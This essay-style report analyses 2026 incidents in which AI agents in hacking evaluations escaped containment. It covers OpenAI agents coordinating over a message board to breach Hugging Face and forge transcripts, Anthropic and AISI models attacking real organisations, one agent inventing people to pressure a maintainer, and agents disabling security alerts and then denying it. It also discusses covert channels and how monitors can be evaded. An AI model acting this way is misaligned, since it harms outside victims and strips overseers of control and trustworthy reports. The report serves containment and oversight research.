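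The following day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It did not yet know that it was the source of the attack. On 19 July, another alarm alerted OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own research systems. While tracing their activity, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its role on 20 July, when staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it already had. OpenAI told the public a day later.

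The numbers come from Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test, and about 1,200 of them, a few per cent, found the new board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents that found the board were easy to recruit. Of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined quickly.

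### Which boundaries failed

The network boundary failed because a connection that OpenAI permitted depended on software with a previously unknown flaw. This was mainly a failure to contain the agents' actions, since they affected other people's machines. Containment of the process also partly failed. Agents gained control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so their commands ran where they shouldn't have, but the models that produced those commands kept running on OpenAI's chips.

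The boundary between agents concerned information. In Lampson's terms, the message board was a storage channel. At first the agents could use it without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same login for the package service, and it let them write as well as read. No software patch would have closed this channel, because the service was working as designed.

These two boundaries both ran through the package service, although they look separate on a diagram. An agent that found a way to the internet could immediately tell hundreds of others about it. The case is a fairly clear example of why security controls must be independent of one another, which OpenAI's report lists among its lessons.

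Detection is part of control rather than any of the four meanings of containment, because operators can't stop what they haven't noticed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The team that saw the notes in May and the people who handled the July outage each seem to have lacked information the other had. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Eight weeks passed between the first internet access in May and the discovery on 20 July.

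OpenAI also says that the monitoring it uses on its products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, but that monitoring was among the safeguards it had left off. It makes sense to switch off a filter that blocks hacking in a test of hacking, because the filter would distort the results. It's harder to see why the monitoring had to be off too.

Watching the agents might not have been enough if they could alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found that in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another. Every case they found was a small trial, but they can't rule out larger ones, since a better forgery would be harder to spot.

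OpenAI does not list the weights among the things that left its systems. There was some cause to worry about them, because by 19 July agents had administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's machines and access to credentials for its cloud services. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down every job using the research model's family and locked the weights away. Six days later it found one more saved version from that family still in light use. Since OpenAI had missed a copy on its own machines, it would find it much harder to be sure about copies on anyone else's.

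### Why the agents attacked

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without doing the task. But some had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They spent the next several days trying to get round this check.

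Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since records of other ExploitGym runs might be stored there. They don't think an answer key was the primary goal, because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no answer. OpenAI's version of the test had no second check and would have accepted the flags the agents already had, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

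OpenAI instead names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident in its summary, which matches the earlier account in Fortune (2026) that the agents were searching Hugging Face for answers. The two readings may describe different days. On 9 July an agent broke into an application on another company's cloud, hoping to find a solution, and work on the scorer came to dominate the board afterwards. OpenAI's summary also describes the worry about the scorer, so the disagreement is mostly about which motive mattered more.

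What the agents were looking for still matters for prevention. If they were looking for answers, keeping the answers off the internet would remove most of the incentive. If they were looking for information about how somebody would judge them, any organisation that might hold a clue becomes a target, and nobody can list those organisations in advance.

Both interpretations rest on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted as they did. There was also far too much of this text for three people to read in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

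Nobody has found signs of malice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents showed some awareness of their limits. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems, and a third then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined in partly because the research would be useful to everyone on the board and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

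Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the results. They acted as though losing one instance mattered little while others carried on, which is relevant to whether the threat of deletion can deter a model. However, the agents that recruited volunteers looked for ones that had almost used up their budget and had little left to lose, which weakens this evidence.

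Anthropic had earlier run a test in which it told a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to escape from its sandbox. Like AISI's replication tests, this measured ability, not inclination. OpenAI's agents had instructions to attack a particular program inside the test, but nobody told them to leave, and they arrived at that means themselves. This makes the July incident more worrying in one way, because the usual reassurance about escape tests, that the model was only following instructions, doesn't apply. But the incident doesn't cleanly show what models do by default, because OpenAI had trained the research model to keep going, removed its safeguards, set it to hacking and given it tasks it couldn't finish. An ordinary assistant asked to tidy a spreadsheet has much less reason to look for weaknesses.

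(Less reason isn't none. The earliest attempt that OpenAI describes, on 8 May, came from an agent working on a spreadsheet whose linked files it couldn't open.)

CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That seems right, since better containment would have stopped these agents, and agents that gave up on an impossible task wouldn't have tested the containment so hard.

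### What outsiders could confirm

Hugging Face discovered the break-in independently and announced it before OpenAI knew it was involved, so there is no doubt that it happened. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service, so evidence from the victim links the attack to OpenAI. The counts of agents and messages come from Wijk and colleagues, who used data that OpenAI supplied.

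The investigators were only partly independent of OpenAI. METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates and could remove anything that wasn't already public. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, though they stand by their findings.

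Their remit didn't cover what happened in training in May, how badly the agents compromised OpenAI's own network, how well the company responded or whether its repairs would work. They didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it wasn't part of their job. The security firm CrowdStrike validated some key findings, but it was working for OpenAI. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, though a company has little reason to invent such a story about itself. OpenAI's statements that reflect better on it, such as that no customer data was affected, deserve a little more caution.

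### The September incident

After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and removed many of the routes by which models could reach the internet. On 20 September, a research model still reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. A configuration mistake had given it limited access, which it used to put questions to a public chatbot. The harm seems to have been slight compared with July, but this time OpenAI had been trying hard to prevent such access.

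The alarms worked much better. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a highest-priority alert less than twelve minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer picked it up three minutes later. But the model kept running for nearly two and a half hours before somebody stopped it manually. A fast off switch like OpenAI's Control Room wouldn't have helped much, because most of the delay came before anybody gave the order to stop. Two and a half hours is about a fifth of the time the agents needed in July to take over several groups of Hugging Face's machines.

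OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, and restarted on 1 October.

### The rebuilt training environment

OpenAI described its new arrangements in posts of 23 October and 18 November. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access, practising on a stored copy of the web instead, and may communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* lists the layers around them as restricted containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring, arranged so that an agent that gets past one still faces the others. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the rule will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI hasn't described those safeguards.

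During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its strongest hacking models attack the new environment. They found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines, and a way for isolated agents to signal to one another through the timing of shared hardware. This signaling method is a covert channel of the kind Lampson warned about in 1973, and it needed no network connection or shared file.

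OpenAI says it has fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs and sent the fixes to the people who maintain those programs. For the signalling between agents, Engadget mentions added monitoring for attempts to collaborate. If that is the whole remedy, the channel is still there and containment again depends on detecting its use. This would be a reasonable choice, since closing such channels completely has always meant giving up a good deal of speed.

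OpenAI's overall claim is quite narrow. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company says the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". There may still be routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones where the monitors would detect the activity. The result also applies only to the models that did the attacking. A stronger model might find a route they missed, and OpenAI accepts this to the extent that it has set aside computing power to keep repeating the exercise and now considers the results when deciding whether training can go ahead.

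Using models this way seems well worth doing, because they can try far more things than a human team could. But it assumes that they report everything they find, and after July nobody should fully trust an agent's own record. No outside body has yet published a check of the new environment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, including METR, would begin assessing its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

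OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone is not enough to restrain highly capable models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of OpenAI's post of 18 November. The company isolates a model strictly during training. Once staff start using the model for their own work, they can give it access to more of the internet, to internal messages and to the company's code. From then on, OpenAI depends more on alignment and real-time monitoring.

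Clubic reports that agents had already interfered with the monitoring. In early October, one doing an internal programming job turned off the alerts to the security team. Another removed its own monitoring software and then denied it. OpenAI says both agents considered whether to leave the safeguards in place and took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

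## Tests that were connected to the internet, 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, in which its agents had exploited a flaw in the software at their boundary, Anthropic searched its own hacking tests for anything similar. It found that its models had reached real companies without breaking through anything, because the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

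### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The model's task each time was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The security firm Irregular had built the test environments. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Neither noticed until the review in July, although the earliest of these runs dated from April.

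The consequences differed between the three cases:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's later account adds that it deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it before the library removed it about an hour later. Anthropic now believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages in order to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.
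- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. The July review, which relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, had missed some runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

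This makes it less likely that Anthropic has overlooked another bad case, but a Claude model was judging the conduct of Claude models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that the same partner built all four tests. The four cases may therefore be closer to one repeated mistake than to four separate accidents.

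Meta also confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had broken into an outside company after a comparable error in testing, according to the Greek technology site Infocom. Google took about four months to confirm that its model Gemini had breached a system in May, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar column by an executive of the security company Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says the actions reached an outside party in about half of them. His own tally of incidents is over 80.

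### A test with deliberate internet access

The UK's AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, because it wanted to measure what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have, and because the agents needed to download tools. It had also switched off the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI normally use to block hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in which seven models tried to solve one of two simulated networks. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

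In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who still refused the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Agents also sent deceptive messages to real people. One agent left messages offering to collaborate, and agents in later runs found those messages and used the accounts it had left behind.

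AISI has found no real-world harm from the unsanctioned actions, but it says only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases. The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself.

Virtual machines kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The internet connection also worked as AISI had intended. But AISI had decided where the agents could go without deciding what they could do there. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes from AISI's technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. The agents' actions online were not an escape, and more secure virtual machines would not have prevented them.

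In Moon and Varshney's terms, Anthropic's tests lacked effect exclusivity, because actions got out through a connection that the testers didn't know was open. Anthropic could have prevented its incidents by checking that the connection was closed. AISI knew about its connection and wanted it, but the policy for it was too loose. AISI needed to restrict or supervise its use.

AISI also made an error in the task prompt for some runs, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. This probably encouraged the bad behaviour, as impossible tasks seem to have done at OpenAI. The error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

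### Configuration errors or capable agents

Some commentators think these incidents were ordinary configuration errors. In ITPro's *The OpenAI and Anthropic containment breaches are a bit spooky*, managing editor Jane McCallion argues that AI can only act within the parameters people set, and that businesses should keep checking their settings. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, separates Anthropic's case from OpenAI's for a similar reason. Anthropic's testers had relied on a vendor's statement that a tool had no internet access, which he distinguishes from the firewall rule that actually controls access.

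Anthropic's incidents began with test environments that were unintentionally connected to the internet, and Anthropic believes that none would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But an open connection does harm only if something uses it. Each of Anthropic's runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions in its run, many of them to get past obstacles to publishing its package, the first of which would have stopped a simple program.

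In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. It has since withdrawn that judgement, and Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. Its researchers tested the Mythos 5 case in several ways:

- They showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the responses its tools had received, one at a time. Those instances judged 79% of them to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly did so about 1% of the time.
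- They restarted the run from two early points with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this more often, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a line in the output stated outright that the target was on the public internet, it always abandoned its original route.
- They inserted a reminder to stay within the task. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier.

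Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. These experiments used edited transcripts, and language models graded many of the results, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. The July report had also presented the fact that the research model stopped as reassuring. When the researchers reran that case, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped by chance the first time.

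A model's disposition therefore matters, along with its ability and human error. In a replica of one of these situations, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. More advanced models are therefore not always more dangerous. However, according to AISI's list of publications, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

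### What the share of runs can show

The two explanations concern different parts of a simple product:

incidents = *N* × *p* × *q*

Here *N* is the number of test runs, *p* is the share in which an agent can reach outsiders, and *q* is the share of those in which it does something to them that nobody authorized. People who blame configuration errors are talking about *p*, while people who blame the agents are talking about *q* and how much damage each incident does.

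Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to 0.004%, or about one in 23,500. The 141,006 were runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and some may not have had an open connection. The rate therefore combines *p*, the chance that a run had an open connection, with *q*, the chance that the model misused it. At AISI every run had internet access, so *p* was 1, and *q* was 10 out of 122, or about 8%. If Anthropic's agents had misused an open connection equally often, six such runs would mean that only about 73 of the 141,006 had one. A count of the runs that were actually online would show whether that guess is close.

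AISI's figures also allow a comparison between models in one setting:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Open internet access can't explain these differences, because every model had it. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave and the runs were independent, there would be less than a 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten bad runs. But the runs weren't fully independent, since some agents picked up what earlier ones had left. The comparison also can't show whether a model stayed within its task because it was better behaved or because it wasn't capable enough to come up with the idea of leaving it.

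A better experiment would put several generations of models into a sealed imitation of the internet, with the same accidental opening in each run. Researchers would record how often each model used the opening and how far it got. If older, weaker models did as much damage as newer ones, the configuration error would be the main problem. If all the models used the opening about equally often but the damage grew with ability, capable agents would be turning small errors into large ones. However, models may behave differently in an imitation. In Anthropic's replica, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

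A test from December 2026 gives some support to the second reading. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had misconfigured the network's router, which gave the attackers a better starting position than intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, it couldn't use it to take over the network. The models were told to attack, the network had no human defenders, and the newer models might have won without the mistake, so the test is evidence about ability, not about how often an agent would misuse an opening.

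On balance, configuration errors made these incidents possible, and the agents' persistence made them serious. Large organisations will always misconfigure something, and an error that was once harmless can now lead to a break-in at another company. Checking settings therefore matters more than it did, but it is a fragile defence on its own.

At the end of July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reasonably cautioned that two companies' disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures make a pattern more plausible. Pinsent Masons mentions suspicions that the incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models. That is hard to reconcile with the AISI case, in which a government body reported its own failure and GitHub, where much of the activity took place, confirmed that some of the activity had broken the site's rules.

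### Four responses

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) reports that the institute has finished a first phase of security work with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and can resume most testing.

On 16 October three American agencies issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which makes ten recommendations for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for AI. According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order now requires this in official communications, so the term doesn't mean that the agencies think a superintelligence has arrived.

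Scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published an open letter about the incidents. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 signatories from 34 countries, and Infocom later reported 499. Australia then published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November, as guidance for organisations that test AI for hacking or cyber defence.

| Response | What it calls for | Whom it binds | Internet access |
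|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's changes | Tighter network controls, live monitoring and better test design | AISI, by its own commitment | Allowed when staff can justify it |
| The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Limited permissions, monitoring, fast shutdown, checks before restarting, and reporting | Nobody | Only approved destinations where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| The scientists' letter | High-assurance containment, an international standards body and required reporting of failures | Nobody | None at first, until there are standards for safer access |
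| Australia's guidance | Threat modelling, limited permissions, short-lived credentials and tested shutdown procedures | Nobody; it is advice | A risk to assess in advance |

The American agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". These measures are those an operator uses to set the scope of a task or keep people in charge. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action.

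This definition is useful because it applies even if nobody breaks a barrier. The word "implicit" seems to cover AISI's case, in which the agents exceeded limits that nobody had written down. The agencies also give exploiting a misconfiguration as an example, which fits Anthropic's case. But the same damage doesn't count as a control incident if a hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to do it. The Mitiga executive objects to this exclusion in TechRadar, and the difference presumably wouldn't matter to the victim.

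The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but didn't. A test that was meant to be offline but was connected to the internet would probably qualify, even if no agent had used the connection. If companies reported such cases, researchers could estimate *p* and *q* separately.

The agencies advise operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", without waiting for proof that the agents' capability, rather than error, is the main cause of incidents. The National Law Review summarises further practices that address problems in Anthropic's case. Investigators should check their findings with people and with models from outside the family under investigation. Before restarting, operators should verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying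 what the agent did.

Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

TechRadar's columnist also complains that the practices are written for laboratories and leave out the organisations that agents attack. This is partly fair, because the practices include notifying affected parties but give them little help in protecting themselves. Prompt notice would help them a lot. He says OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened.

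### Whether to disconnect by default

The scientists' letter proposes the strictest limit on internet access. Its signatories want organisations that develop, deploy or test AI models capable of hacking to begin by air-gapping them. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* describes this in one place as a rule for testing, but the letter's wording includes deployment. Air-gapping deployed models would be a far bigger change, because customers couldn't use them over the internet.

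News reports also differ on what air-gapping means. NDTV describes it as physically cutting models off from the internet, while dpa-AFX includes logical isolation, which software can provide. OpenAI's offline training might meet dpa-AFX's definition but not NDTV's.

The letter's signatories ask for more research on both containment and alignment, and don't treat the first as a substitute for the second. They also accept much of the configuration argument. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter's description of some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices".

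An air gap would have prevented both Anthropic's incidents and AISI's. But Anthropic already meant its tests to be offline, so a rule requiring this would have changed nothing unless somebody had checked. The best argument for a physical gap may be that it is easier to check, because an inspector can look for a cable instead of reading through what may be hundreds of firewall rules.

AISI also had a serious reason for allowing access. An agent that can't download ordinary tools may do worse in a test than it would in a criminal's hands, and a government that relied on the result would underestimate the danger. The American approach of approving particular sites is a compromise, but it wouldn't necessarily have stopped AISI's agents. The most serious attempt took place on GitHub, which might well have been approved because it is an obvious place to get software. The controls would also have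 to limit what agents can do on each site, for instance by letting them download files but not post anything. AISI says it is building fine-grained controls.

Australia's guidance cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In July, Anthropic thought Claude might not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Its later experiments with reminders suggest that such an instruction helps but can lose much of its effect within a few steps. The American agencies also recommend clear instructions, as one control among many.

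The responses also differ on disclosure. The scientists want organisations to be required to report containment failures to an international body, which would eventually make them public. The American agencies ask companies to meet any existing reporting duties and to share further details voluntarily. The National Law Review expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct anyway. NDTV notes that no US federal law currently governs these models specifically.
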